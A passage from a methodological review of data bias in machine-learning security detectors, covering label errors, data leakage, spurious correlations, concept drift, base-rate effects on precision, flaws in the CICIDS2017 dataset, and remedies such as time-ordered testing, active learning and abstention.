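A classifier learns from its labels, so it also learns their errors. For malware, researchers often take labels from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus scanners, and Arp and colleagues warn that these verdicts are not always consistent. They can also change. Suppose a researcher counts a file as malware once ten scanners flag it, and three scanners flag a new program on its first day but forty flag it a month later. A dataset labelled on the first day lists the program as benign, so the model learns to treat new malware like it as harmless. If the test data has the same labels, a correct detection counts as a false positive.

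In a security operations center (SOC), the labels come mostly from rules or from closed tickets. A model trained on labels from rules learns to imitate those rules and to miss the same attacks. Tickets have a different problem. If busy analysts routinely dismiss one noisy alert without looking, the model learns to dismiss it too, and any real attack among those tickets enters the training data as a benign example.

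Language models are a new source of unchecked labels. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models in security and judged that 15 relied, or probably relied, at least partly on labels that a language model had assigned and nobody had verified.

### Training on information from the future

Arp and colleagues use the term data snooping for training with information that would not be available in practice. In the most obvious form, a researcher shuffles a year of malware and splits it at random, so the model trains on samples from December and is tested on samples from March. Its training data then includes descendants of the malware in the test, which no detector would have in use. Less obviously, a researcher may remove outliers using statistics from the whole dataset, including the test data, or try several alert thresholds and report the one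 that did best on the test.

A single attack can also leave thousands of nearly identical records in network data. Intrusion datasets usually consist of flows, each summarising one connection with features such as its duration and number of packets. Someone guessing passwords on one server produces many flows that differ very little. A random split puts some of them in the training data and the rest in the test data, so the model is tested on near copies of flows it was trained on.

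Scores above 99 per cent are common when the same attack campaign appears in both training and test data, and Campos cites a decision tree that reached 100 per cent. Campos first reproduced typical experiments, then repeated them with whole campaigns held out of training, and scores fell. Classifiers that only had to separate attacks from benign traffic often kept acceptable overall scores, while those that had to name the type of attack frequently failed on the rarer types. Many public datasets do not mark where one campaign ends, so Campos sometimes held out whole days instead. Some of those days contained attack tools that were missing from the training data, so part of the fall reflects unfamiliar tools rather than the removal of near copies of the test data from training. The harder test is still closer to a SOC's situation, because a SOC also meets unfamiliar tools.

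In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) found that randomly splitting 3.6 million flows from a test network of smart devices raised the share of attacks detected by up to 14 per cent, compared with a split that kept each recording session whole.

Test design also makes published rankings of algorithms hard to use. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes studies that are each careful but disagree about which algorithm is best. One found that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were 99.9 per cent accurate, compared with 98 per cent for neural networks. Two others ranked different kinds of neural network first. Le argues that test design explains the disagreement better than the algorithms do, because the studies made different design choices, which can change a score by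 more than the gap between first and second place.

Language models may also have been trained on the public test sets used to evaluate them. This is difficult to check because many of the companies that train them no longer describe the training data in detail. Evertz and colleagues simulated the problem by adding a fifth of the test data to the data they used to fine-tune models to find vulnerable code. The models' F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose by between 0.08 and 0.11.

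### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that separates the classes in the data but has nothing to do with the attack. Arp and colleagues describe a hypothetical dataset in which many attacks come from one region of the network, so the model learns a range of addresses instead of the attackers' behaviour. Roy and Minu found a real example in their data, where a single machine had sent 99.5 per cent of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories.

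Timestamps affected the results more than addresses did. The people who made the recordings had staged each type of attack in its own period, so the date alone was a strong clue to the type of attack. Roy and Minu trained models with and without the time of each flow and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for benign and attack traffic. A model built from decision trees scored 92.58 per cent on the behaviour of the traffic alone and 99.28 per cent when it also had the timestamps. Trees can split time into intervals, so one branch can isolate the hours of a particular attack and the next can look for large packets within them. A linear model can only learn that later flows are more suspicious, or less, and it scored 90.62 per cent with or without timestamps.

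On a live network, every new event falls after the last time slice, so those branches are useless. Testing on whole recording sessions held out of training did not expose the shortcut, because each attack's test sessions came from the same period as its training sessions.

When Roy and Minu removed only the machines' addresses, the tree model's score barely changed, from 88.36 to 88.07 per cent. It rose to 92.58 per cent only after they also removed port numbers and protocol details, which suggests that those fields had made the model rely on details specific to the test network. This gain is uncertain, though, because scores varied by six to eight points across three runs. Removing the contextual fields also reduced detection of DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine contacts its controller through domain name lookups, from 27.78 per cent to zero.

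Arp and colleagues point out that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the detector's job. An address on a list of anonymising services is a fair reason to look at a sign-in, but the address of a laboratory's attack machine is no use to a bank.

Models sometimes learn to use better evidence when a shortcut is removed from their training data. Arp and colleagues tested two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, using entries to Google's Code Jam contest. Contestants tend to paste the same template into every entry, whether or not they need it. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files only, accuracy fell by 48 per cent. After they retrained the programs without it, accuracy was only 6 to 7 per cent below the original level. They also found shortcuts in a neural network that looks for software vulnerabilities.

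### Concept drift

Concept drift is change over time in attacks or normal activity that makes a trained model less accurate. Attackers cause some of it deliberately by changing their methods until a model no longer detects them.

Ordinary business changes cause drift too. Ghantasala and colleagues' login detector gives a sign-in a higher score the rarer its country is for that user. Suppose a company starts routing all its staff through a gateway in the Netherlands. An employee with 200 sign-ins in the past fortnight from four countries, none of them the Netherlands, scores 5.3 on the first morning, the same as an intruder from a new country would. The employee's colleagues also score 5.3, and the queue fills with false positives.

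A week later, about half of the 200 sign-ins on record are Dutch, and the score has fallen to 0.7. The alerts stop. An intruder who signs in to any account in the company from a Dutch address now also scores 0.7, although nobody decided to allow this.

The proportion of attacks can also change while the attacks look the same, which researchers call label shift. A model trained on data in which one event in 1,000 was malicious will overestimate the probability of an attack when the rate falls to one in 10,000.

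Drift is hard to notice because a missed attack raises no alert, and retraining can make the problem worse. If a new kind of attack goes unnoticed and the team then retrains on activity from that period, the training data will include the attack as benign. Campos notes the same risk for anomaly detectors, which may learn to treat malicious activity as normal.

### Partial and scattered logs

An incomplete set of logs harms a model even if every record in it is correct. In the Frankfurt intrusion, the evidence was spread across the sign-in log, the mail system and the SAP business software. The sign-in log alone shows one odd login, and the mail logs alone show a new mailbox rule of a kind that many employees create. A model trained on only one of these logs cannot learn the sequence across systems, because no training example contains it.

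A detector can learn from gaps in the logs as well as from their contents. Suppose a company turns on detailed logging for a machine only after an incident there. Most records with the extra fields then come from compromised machines, so a model can learn to treat the presence of those fields as a sign of compromise. When the company later turns on detailed logging everywhere, the model produces false positives on machines throughout the network.

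Removing incomplete records can also skew a dataset. For one test in *Beyond performance metrics*, González-Ramos and Chamoso (2026) cut UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, from 2.54 million records to 2,300 by removing duplicates and incomplete records, then sampling the rest to balance the classes. They also note that some features are missing because of the protocol a connection used. Deleting every incomplete record therefore risks removing particular kinds of traffic. They present the results from this subset as exploratory only.

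### Why rare attacks make good scores misleading

The faults described so far distort what a model learns. Even if a model has learned the right thing, its scores are misleading because attacks are rare.

Take 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of benign events. It catches 99 attacks. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,900 events, which is about 1,000. Analysts therefore receive about 1,099 alerts, of which 9 per cent are real. In general,

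precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches and f is the share of benign events that it wrongly flags. Here that is (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001), or 0.09.

Catching every attack would add one real alert and leave precision at 9 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent, a tenth of its present value. The table shows the same detector at different base rates.

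| Share of events that are malicious | Alerts per million events | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 8 | 124,625 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,890 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,989 | 49.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,099 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,010 | 1.0% |

UNSW-NB15 has about seven benign records for every attack, which puts it in the second row. One flow in five was an attack in the data that Roy and Minu used. The same detector can therefore have about 99 per cent precision on a standard dataset and 9 per cent or less in a SOC, even if its detection and false positive rates stay the same. The 0.01 per cent that Ndichu and colleagues cite is the share of alerts that are real attacks, and attacks would probably be an even smaller share of raw events.

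The ROC curve, a popular chart, plots the detection rate against the false positive rate and so leaves out the base rate. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector that looks nearly perfect on the curve because it catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of benign events. With one attack for every 100 benign events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

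Class imbalance, a large difference between the numbers of benign and malicious examples, also causes problems in training. If 9,999 of every 10,000 examples are benign, a model can be right 99.99 per cent of the time by never raising an alert. Developers therefore often discard benign examples until the classes are closer in size, as Campos did. This helps the model learn what attacks look like, but if the classes end up equal, its scores will be calibrated for a setting where half of all events are attacks.

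Bayes' theorem gives the correction. The odds of an attack are the probability that an event is malicious divided by the probability that it is benign, so a probability of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1. The odds for a particular event depend on how common attacks are in general (the class odds) and on how much more typical its features are of attacks than of benign activity. Discarding benign examples at random changes the class odds and leaves the comparison of features alone. To recover the real odds, one replaces the class odds from training with those of the network:

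real odds = model's odds × (real class odds ÷ training class odds)

If a detector is trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign events, but only one real event in 10,000 is malicious, its scores have to be corrected by the real class odds of 1 to 9,999. A score of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1, which become 99 × 1/9,999, a probability of about 1 per cent. A score of 99.9 per cent becomes about 9 per cent. The score has to reach 99.99 per cent before the event is as likely as not to be an attack.

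An analyst who sees alerts scored "99 per cent" and finds nothing wrong with 99 out of 100 of them will reasonably conclude that the model is broken, although it may rank events very well. Correcting the scores for the real share of attacks doesn't change that ranking, so it makes no difference to a team that reviews the top 50 events each day. It matters when analysts see the score or when the score triggers an automatic response. The correction assumes that the model's scores were accurate probabilities for the mix of classes in its training data, and that each class looks the same on the real network as it did in training. Sampling bias and drift both undermine the second assumption.

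### Errors in CICIDS2017

CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is one of the most used datasets for testing intrusion detectors. The institute recorded five days of staged attacks and simulated office traffic in July 2017, then converted the recording into about 2.8 million flows with 15 labels.

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined each step in the construction of an intrusion detection dataset and found that the software that grouped packets into flows misread how connections end. Under TCP, the protocol behind most web and email traffic, each side sends a closing message, and the connection ends only when both have done so. The software closed the flow at the first message, so the last few packets became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftover flows made up 25.9 per cent of the dataset.

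The labels were also faulty because the dataset's makers marked every flow between the attacker and the victim during the hours of the attack as an attack, whatever it contained. Many of these connections had failed or carried no data. In the botnet traffic, for example, the controller had refused two out of three connections. Engelen and colleagues relabelled the empty connections as "attempted" attacks. They also found that one attack tool, which should have exhausted a web server by holding connections open, had instead sent requests for the server to close them. Altogether they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 per cent of the data.

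They then trained a random forest on the original and the corrected versions, counting attempted attacks as benign. They kept a quarter of each version for testing.

| Traffic | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic (weighted average) | 2,827,912 | 2,705,175 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
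| Cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page) | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection (slipping commands to a database) | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan (probing for open services) | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The average score did not change, because benign traffic and a few very large attacks dominate it, but the botnet score changed a great deal. On the original data, the classifier had learned to recognise refused connections, a side effect of the staging, instead of botnet traffic. The scores for the smallest categories mean little. The SQL injection test, for example, contained only three flows, and the classifier missed all three.

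The corrections changed both the training and test data, so the rise from 0.60 to 0.99 shows that the old labels had confused the classifier but is much weaker evidence that the new classifier would catch more real botnets. The training and test flows also came from the same five days, so correcting the records does not remove the near copies that inflate scores.

In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, Lanvin and colleagues later also reported duplicated and misordered packets and unlabelled attacks. Pekar and Jozsa (2024) compared five versions of the data in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*. They found that about 64,000 of Thursday's port-scan flows had no attack label in either the original or Engelen and colleagues' version. A model trained on either version therefore learns from port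 scans labelled as benign on Thursday and as attacks on Friday.

Yet when Pekar and Jozsa trained random forests on all five versions, the scores stayed high. They take this as a sign that the algorithm copes well with imperfect data, but warn that high scores can hide flaws. The warning seems more important, because a model can do well on any version if the test data shares the errors of the training data, and an average near 0.99 can hide poor detection of an attack with a few hundred flows.

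*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, by Liu and colleagues, reports errors in both CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) reports that some features in a newer dataset, HIKARI2021, seem to work as record numbers. Researchers still use the corrected CICIDS2017, including in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). Removing duplicates and contradictory labels for that study left 1.7 million flows, of which 104 were web attacks. The test set held 32 of these, so each one that a detector misses lowers its recall on web attacks by about three percentage points.

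### How common the faults are

Arp and colleagues looked for their ten pitfalls in 30 papers published at four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90 per cent of the papers and data snooping in 73 per cent. Testing only in a laboratory, using unsuitable performance measures and failing to consider attacks on the model itself each affected more than half. The papers discussed only 22 per cent of the pitfalls found in them.

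The reviewers marked spurious correlations as present in 20 per cent of the papers. The true share may well be higher, because some papers did not try to explain the model's decisions and the reviewers gave them the benefit of the doubt. Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their view. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the 30 papers, and on average they agreed with 63 per cent of the findings. All accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls. The researchers chose the 30 papers by hand as prominent examples, so the percentages describe well-known academic work, not commercial detectors.

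Evertz and colleagues extended the audit to language models, with a new list of nine pitfalls. They reviewed 72 papers from security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and every one had at least one pitfall. The most common, fully present in 53 papers, was not stating exactly which model the researchers had used. This matters because models with similar names behave differently. When Evertz and colleagues gave the same hate-speech task to three versions of GPT-4, the share of hateful posts detected ranged from 41 to 82 per cent.

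In their detailed count, the reviewers found that 47 of the 72 papers (65 per cent) had or probably had data leakage, although they give the figure as 57 per cent in another passage. In 27 of the 47, they inferred leakage from circumstances, such as the test data being online before the model's training ended. Many of the 72 papers study attacks on language models rather than detection. Arp, Quiring and Wressnegger worked on both audits, so the second is more a continuation of the first than an independent check. Campos's results, which come from rerunning experiments rather than reading papers, are better independent support.

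Other researchers are trying to automate such audits. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) tests whether language models can read a security paper and spot signs of the pitfalls that Arp and colleagues described.

The language-model study by González-Ramos and Chamoso had several of these problems. They compared conventional classifiers with Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model that Meta released in December 2024, and the classifiers did better. A program first turned each record into sentences for Llama to read. One template described a connection of 125.3 milliseconds as "short-lived connection typical of automated traffic", so the text already contained part of the judgement that the model had to make. They balanced the classes by sampling and ignored the order of events, so, as they acknowledge, the results do not capture concept drift. The UNSW-NB15 dataset had been public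 since 2015, so by Evertz and colleagues' criterion Llama had probably seen it in training.

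## Methods for measuring and reducing data bias

Ordinary test scores don't reveal most of these faults, so reducing data bias starts with tests that do. Some methods then change the training data by changing the mix of examples, correcting labels or adding recent examples. Others limit the damage without changing the data, either by warning the team that conditions have changed or by holding back doubtful decisions. Nearly all of these methods need correct labels, which security staff say they lack.

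### Testing in time order

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for a realistic test of a malware classifier:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- In each test period, the benign and malicious examples must come from the same dates. Otherwise the model can separate them by age, for instance because only the newer, benign apps use a recently added Android function.
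- The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use. Estimates for Android apps ranged from 6 to 18.8 per cent, and the researchers settled on 10 per cent.

They applied the rules to 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, training on those from 2014 and testing on those from 2015 and 2016. The detectors included Drebin and MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, Drebin's F1 was 0.91 and MaMaDroid's was 0.83. Under the three rules, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

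Training on older apps and testing on newer ones does not by itself remove bias from an evaluation. With this split, MaMaDroid had an F1 score of 0.96 when 90 per cent of the apps in both the training and test data were malware. A program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

To sum up a long test in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced AUT, the average area under a performance curve over time. The tester computes a score such as F1 for each month, averages each pair of neighbouring months, and then averages those results:

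AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f₍N−1₎ + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of months and f₁ to f_N are the monthly scores. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the averages of each pair of consecutive scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. These add up to 2.10, and dividing by three gives an AUT of 0.70.

Over 24 months, AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network using Drebin's features. MaMaDroid had the best scores of the three in the original papers. Drebin beat the neural network in the first few months, so a team that retrains often might still choose Drebin.

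A detector that scored 0.70 every month would also have an AUT of 0.70, although by the fourth month it would be much better than the one that had fallen to 0.5. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) therefore also measures the trend, by calculating the change per month between every pair of months and taking the median. This is about −0.14 for the decaying detector and 0 for the steady one.

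Time-ordered tests also depend on reliable dates. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date stored in each app's code file. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) object that attackers can easily change this date, and that Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. They rebuilt one published dataset twice, from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and from the 2025 collection, using the same date range and sampling rules. The 2025 version had more malware from familiar families in its later years, which they attribute to old malware reappearing. They recommend using the date a store published the app.

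Chow and colleagues also compared two datasets that follow the TESSERACT rules. All five classifiers they tried scored higher on one than on the other over the same years, 2014 to 2018. One possible reason is that the dataset with higher scores contains more obvious malware, since it counted an app as malware only if 15 scanners flagged it, while the other required four. Of the Android datasets they surveyed, 95 per cent broke at least three of their recommendations. Pierazzi and Cavallaro worked on both the TESSERACT paper and this one, so much of this is researchers correcting their own method.

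Ndichu and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for tools that filter alerts, for instance training on the first 70 per cent of the period and testing on the last 30 per cent. They also recommend reporting how performance declines.

### Benchmarks that show drift

For *LAMDA* (2025), Haque, Hossain and colleagues collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test the models without drift. The table gives the average results for LightGBM, a model built from decision trees.

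| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false positive rate fell as the model aged, so a SOC that judged this detector by its false alarms would think it was improving.

Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of benign and malicious apps, which inflates the starting F1 score. If only 10 per cent of apps were malware, the same detection and false positive rates would give an F1 of about 88 per cent in the held-back months. Malware was also scarce in some later years, which lowers F1 even without drift, so the share of malware missed is better evidence of drift. Results varied a lot from year to year.

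Drift is harder to measure on networks because few recordings are long enough. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, a 2026 study of attack detection, uses UGR16, whose background traffic comes from an internet security provider. The reason given is that a recording that has gaps or covers too short a period cannot show drift. In *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025) turned an archive of real traffic into flows and found that tree-based classifiers did well on data from one period but got much worse over time.

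Replaying traffic in order can also show which part of a detector has failed. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained a model on traffic from Monday to Thursday, then replayed Friday's 703,000 flows without changing anything. The model caught only 8 to 18 per cent of the attacks, depending on the features it used. With the full set of features, it still ranked attacks above benign flows fairly well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but most attack scores had dropped below the alert threshold chosen in training. A team that reviews the highest-scoring events each day would have lost much less than one that relies on a fixed threshold.

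The data appear to be CICIDS2017, whose Friday recording is the same size and contains attack types mostly absent from the earlier days. The result therefore probably measures the model's performance on unfamiliar attacks more than its performance under gradual change.

### Resampling and synthetic attacks

Resampling changes the mix of classes in the training data. Pendlebury and colleagues trained on eight months of data from 2014, varying the share of malware from 10 to 50 per cent. They chose the share that worked best on the other four months without exceeding a set error rate. The table compares the original mix with the chosen one over the following two years.

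| Detector | Malware in training | False positives | Malware missed | AUT of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | 965 | 3,851 | 0.58 |
| Drebin | 25% | 2,156 | 2,815 | 0.62 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 274 | 5,689 | 0.32 |
| MaMaDroid | 50% | 4,160 | 2,689 | 0.53 |

MaMaDroid caught 3,000 more malicious apps but produced 3,886 more false positives, or 1.3 per extra detection. If malware were ten times rarer, there would be about 13 false positives per extra detection. Resampling makes a detector raise alerts more readily, but the training data still contains only the attacks someone had already collected.

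This method also gives priority to keeping the benign apps the model is least sure about. The correction for class odds assumes that developers discard examples at random, so it no longer gives exact probabilities.

Developers can create new attack examples instead of discarding benign ones. The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE) takes a rare example, finds a similar one of the same class and creates a new point between them. For example, it might combine password-guessing flows of 10 and 14 packets into a plausible flow of 12 packets, but it might also combine attacks on ports 22 and 3389 into one on port 1705, which the attackers never targeted.

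Le describes a combined model with accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all close to 100 per cent after SMOTE and five-fold cross-validation. These scores are weak evidence of how well the model would detect future attacks, because cross-validation ignores when the data were recorded. A developer who applies SMOTE before splitting the data also puts blends of training examples into the test set.

Image researchers can rotate a photograph of a cat without changing what it shows. But *SoK* (2022), a review of unlabelled data in threat detection, notes that altering a single byte can make many malicious files harmless.

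Staging attacks on a network produces real behaviour that is easy to label, because the researcher knows when each attack ran. *Datasets are not Enough* (2021) describes this as the simplest labelling strategy, but one that struggles to represent real traffic. Honeynets, networks set up as bait, collect real attacks but are a poor source of normal traffic. Arp and colleagues warn against mixing data from incompatible sources, which would rule out combining honeynet traffic with a company's logs. Where no single source is representative, they suggest building several datasets and analysing each separately. This shows how much the results depend on the source, but does not remove the bias.

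### What labelling costs

*Understanding the Process of Data Labeling in Cybersecurity* (Braun, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2024) combined interviews with practitioners, a survey of industry experts and experiments on phishing data. According to CloudSec Weekly's newsletter summary of the study, *Data Labeling in Cybersecurity*, practitioners said that labelling often takes more than 30 per cent of a project's life. They do most of it by hand and have to keep revising it. The cost is hard to state in money because teams spread the work over their other duties.

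Labels also do not always carry over between organisations. The same network address can be harmless in one company and malicious in another, and practitioners told Braun and colleagues that a model trained on one organisation's data rarely works well elsewhere. Buying labelled data therefore does not replace local labelling.

In the survey, 31 per cent of practitioners were unfamiliar with active learning, in which the model selects examples for people to label. CloudSec Weekly does not give the number of respondents, so the 31 per cent could be only a few people.

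The time per label depends on the material. For *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), analysts labelled redacted emails in rounds of 20, which took 10.6 minutes on average, or about half a minute per email. But before the experiment the analysts rated their confidence in labelling correctly at 5.7 out of 10, and afterwards they said each case gave them too little information. Files take longer. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate by Miller and colleagues that an average company could label 80 a day by hand. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) adds that labelling network traffic requires a deep understanding of whatever generated it, which rules out most cheap labour.

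### Cleaning labels

Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels by hand, at least for false positives or a random sample. Where errors remain, developers can use training methods that tolerate wrong labels, or find and remove suspicious labels. They should not remove uncertain cases from the test data, because that makes the test easier than real use.

Several drift benchmarks leave out files with doubtful labels. Pendlebury and colleagues excluded apps that one to three scanners had flagged, about 13 per cent of AndroZoo, because counting them as either class could put some detectors at a disadvantage. Haque and colleagues excluded the same group. A SOC cannot leave out such files, so even these harder tests probably overstate how well a detector would do there.

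Waiting before labeling data also improves the labels. Miller and colleagues found that antivirus verdicts settle after about a year. However, a team that waits a year trains on attacks that are at least a year old, so it reduces label errors but increases drift.

Random labelling errors may do less harm than expected. CloudSec Weekly reports that when Braun and colleagues reversed 40 per cent of the labels in phishing data, F1 fell only from 97 to 92 per cent, although false positives increased. Most labels were still right, and random errors partly cancel out. But errors in a SOC are seldom random, because analysts who routinely dismiss a noisy alert mislabel every real attack behind it in the same way.

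Label errors also limit how low a false positive rate a test can measure. If 1 per cent of the "benign" test examples are really attacks, a perfect detector would flag them and appear to have a false positive rate of 1 per cent, even if the team's target is 0.1 per cent. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), which describes a production system for detecting attacks on language models, gives the working rule that the labelling error for benign data must be lower than the target false positive rate. The system combines labels from several language models, people, signatures and the original data sources, and sends borderline cases and detections from customers' systems to human reviewers.

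### Labelling the most informative cases

The usual form of active learning is uncertainty sampling. Each month the model scores the new examples, analysts label the ones it is least certain about, and the developers retrain the model with the new labels. Pendlebury and colleagues tested this on the apps from 2015 and 2016. The table also shows how many working days the labeling would take at Miller and colleagues' estimate of 80 labels a day.

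| Apps labelled over two years | Working days | AUT, Drebin | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Nine days of labelling improved Drebin more than half as much as 900 days would have. Of all the remedies, this comes closest to addressing the complaint about missing labels, provided the labels are correct.

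Later researchers have tried to learn more from each label. Chen, Ding and Wagner, in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), trained a model to place apps from the same malware family close together, different malware families further apart, and benign apps further away still. This makes a new family more likely to land near known malware than among benign apps.

Other methods let the model label new examples itself, without work from analysts. If the model mislabels an example, it trains on its own mistake, a risk that *SEED* (2026) calls self-poisoning. *CITADEL* (2025) combines the model's labels with a few from analysts, because the model is most likely to mislabel examples that have drifted.

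Herzog and colleagues ran a much harder test of such methods on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained ten classifiers and some variants on the apps from 2021, then gave each 400 new labels a month, which would take five working days at 80 a day. The highest average F1 was 43.5 per cent. Every method lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points a month despite the new labels.

The main weakness was the choice of cases to label. For each of 16 ways of scoring uncertainty, the 400 apps ranked as most uncertain contained between 17 and 31 per cent of that month's errors. Choosing 400 apps at random would have found about 12 per cent. Some models were wrong most often where they were most confident. CADE, for example, relies on errors lying far from the training examples, but on these apps the errors clustered close to them. This makes sense for malware that resembles harmless apps, and choosing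 the cases where the model is least certain cannot find such errors. A team could reserve part of its labelling budget for randomly chosen cases, including ones the model has classified as harmless with high confidence.

The result depends heavily on the dataset. With the same 400 labels a month, the best methods kept F1 between 84 and 93 per cent on three older collections of Android apps, and their scores hardly declined or even rose. The gap between these scores and the low ones on the 2021–2024 collection is not due to the apps alone, because training procedures also differed. But only the 2021–2024 collection follows the advice on publication dates and app stores, so its scores are the better guide to what a defender should expect.

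### Noticing drift and retraining

A team can retrain a model on a fixed schedule or when the data changes. Measuring a drop in detection scores requires fresh labels, so *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) focuses on methods that use only the incoming data. These methods detect sudden changes more easily than gradual or recurring ones.

Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, divided malware samples into batches by date, grouped similar samples into clusters and measured how well separated the clusters were. For each sample, the silhouette coefficient is

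s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A sample with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. If new samples blur the groups so that a = 5 and b = 6, the score drops to 0.17, and a drop of this kind in the average suggests that the data has changed. Models retrained only at those points were far more accurate than a model that never changed, and generally within 1 per cent of models retrained on a fixed schedule. They also needed much less computation.

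This method requires fewer retraining runs, but each run still needs labels. Harmless changes in the data, such as a company's switch to a new gateway, can also set off a drift detector.

Retraining on local data addresses the complaint that outside models do not reflect the organisation, but local attacks are hard to find. If only 0.01 per cent of alerts are linked to a real attack, as in the SOC measurement that Ndichu and colleagues cite, a team with 1,000 alerts a day sees about 36 such alerts a year. The team then has plenty of examples of its own normal activity but too few attacks to train a classifier from scratch. Arp and colleagues mention transfer learning as one way round this, in which the team adjusts a model trained elsewhere using local examples. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that retrained classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time.

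### Holding back doubtful decisions

A detector can also abstain and pass an input to a person when the input looks unlike the training data or the model is unsure. This does not change the data or the model.

In Pendlebury and colleagues' test, abstaining raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72 but put 10,283 apps into quarantine, about 129 days of work at 80 apps a day. Labelling 709 apps and retraining brought nearly the same improvement. For MaMaDroid, abstaining put 3,595 apps into quarantine and lowered AUT from 0.32 to 0.28.

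Herzog and colleagues found that abstaining lowered F1 on the remaining apps for nine of the 16 uncertainty scores. For example, suppose a detector correctly flags 40 malicious apps, wrongly flags 20 benign ones and misses 60 malicious ones. Its F1 is 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 20 + 60), or 0.50. It then withholds its most doubtful decisions, which include 30 of the correct detections, 15 of the false alarms and 10 of the missed apps. The remaining 10 correct detections, 5 false alarms and 50 misses give an F1 of 0.27, which is lower because the detector withheld most of its correct detections but only 25 of its 80 errors.

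F1 on the remaining apps is a harsh measure, as Herzog and colleagues acknowledge, because an analyst who opened the quarantine would find those 30 malicious apps. If nobody has time to open it, the apps go undetected. The choice of uncertainty score matters as much as the classifier. Abstaining with one score cut the F1 of the HCC classifier from 39 to 26 per cent, while another score raised it to 43 per cent. The four best versions compared each new app with labelled examples set aside for the purpose, and they gained six to seven points.

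The analysts' workload is also hard to control. Herzog and colleagues reset the threshold every month so that each method would send analysts about 400 apps, roughly 12 per cent of arrivals on average, but one method sent nearly 24 per cent. *DRMD* (2025) uses one learning process to train a model both to classify apps and to decide when to abstain. It had the highest F1 in Herzog and colleagues' comparison, but abstaining raised its F1 by only 0.1 points.

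### Tests in working SOCs

The drift, retraining and abstention experiments all replayed stored apps or recorded traffic. Herzog and colleagues also assumed that every selected app gets its correct label immediately, which a SOC cannot arrange.

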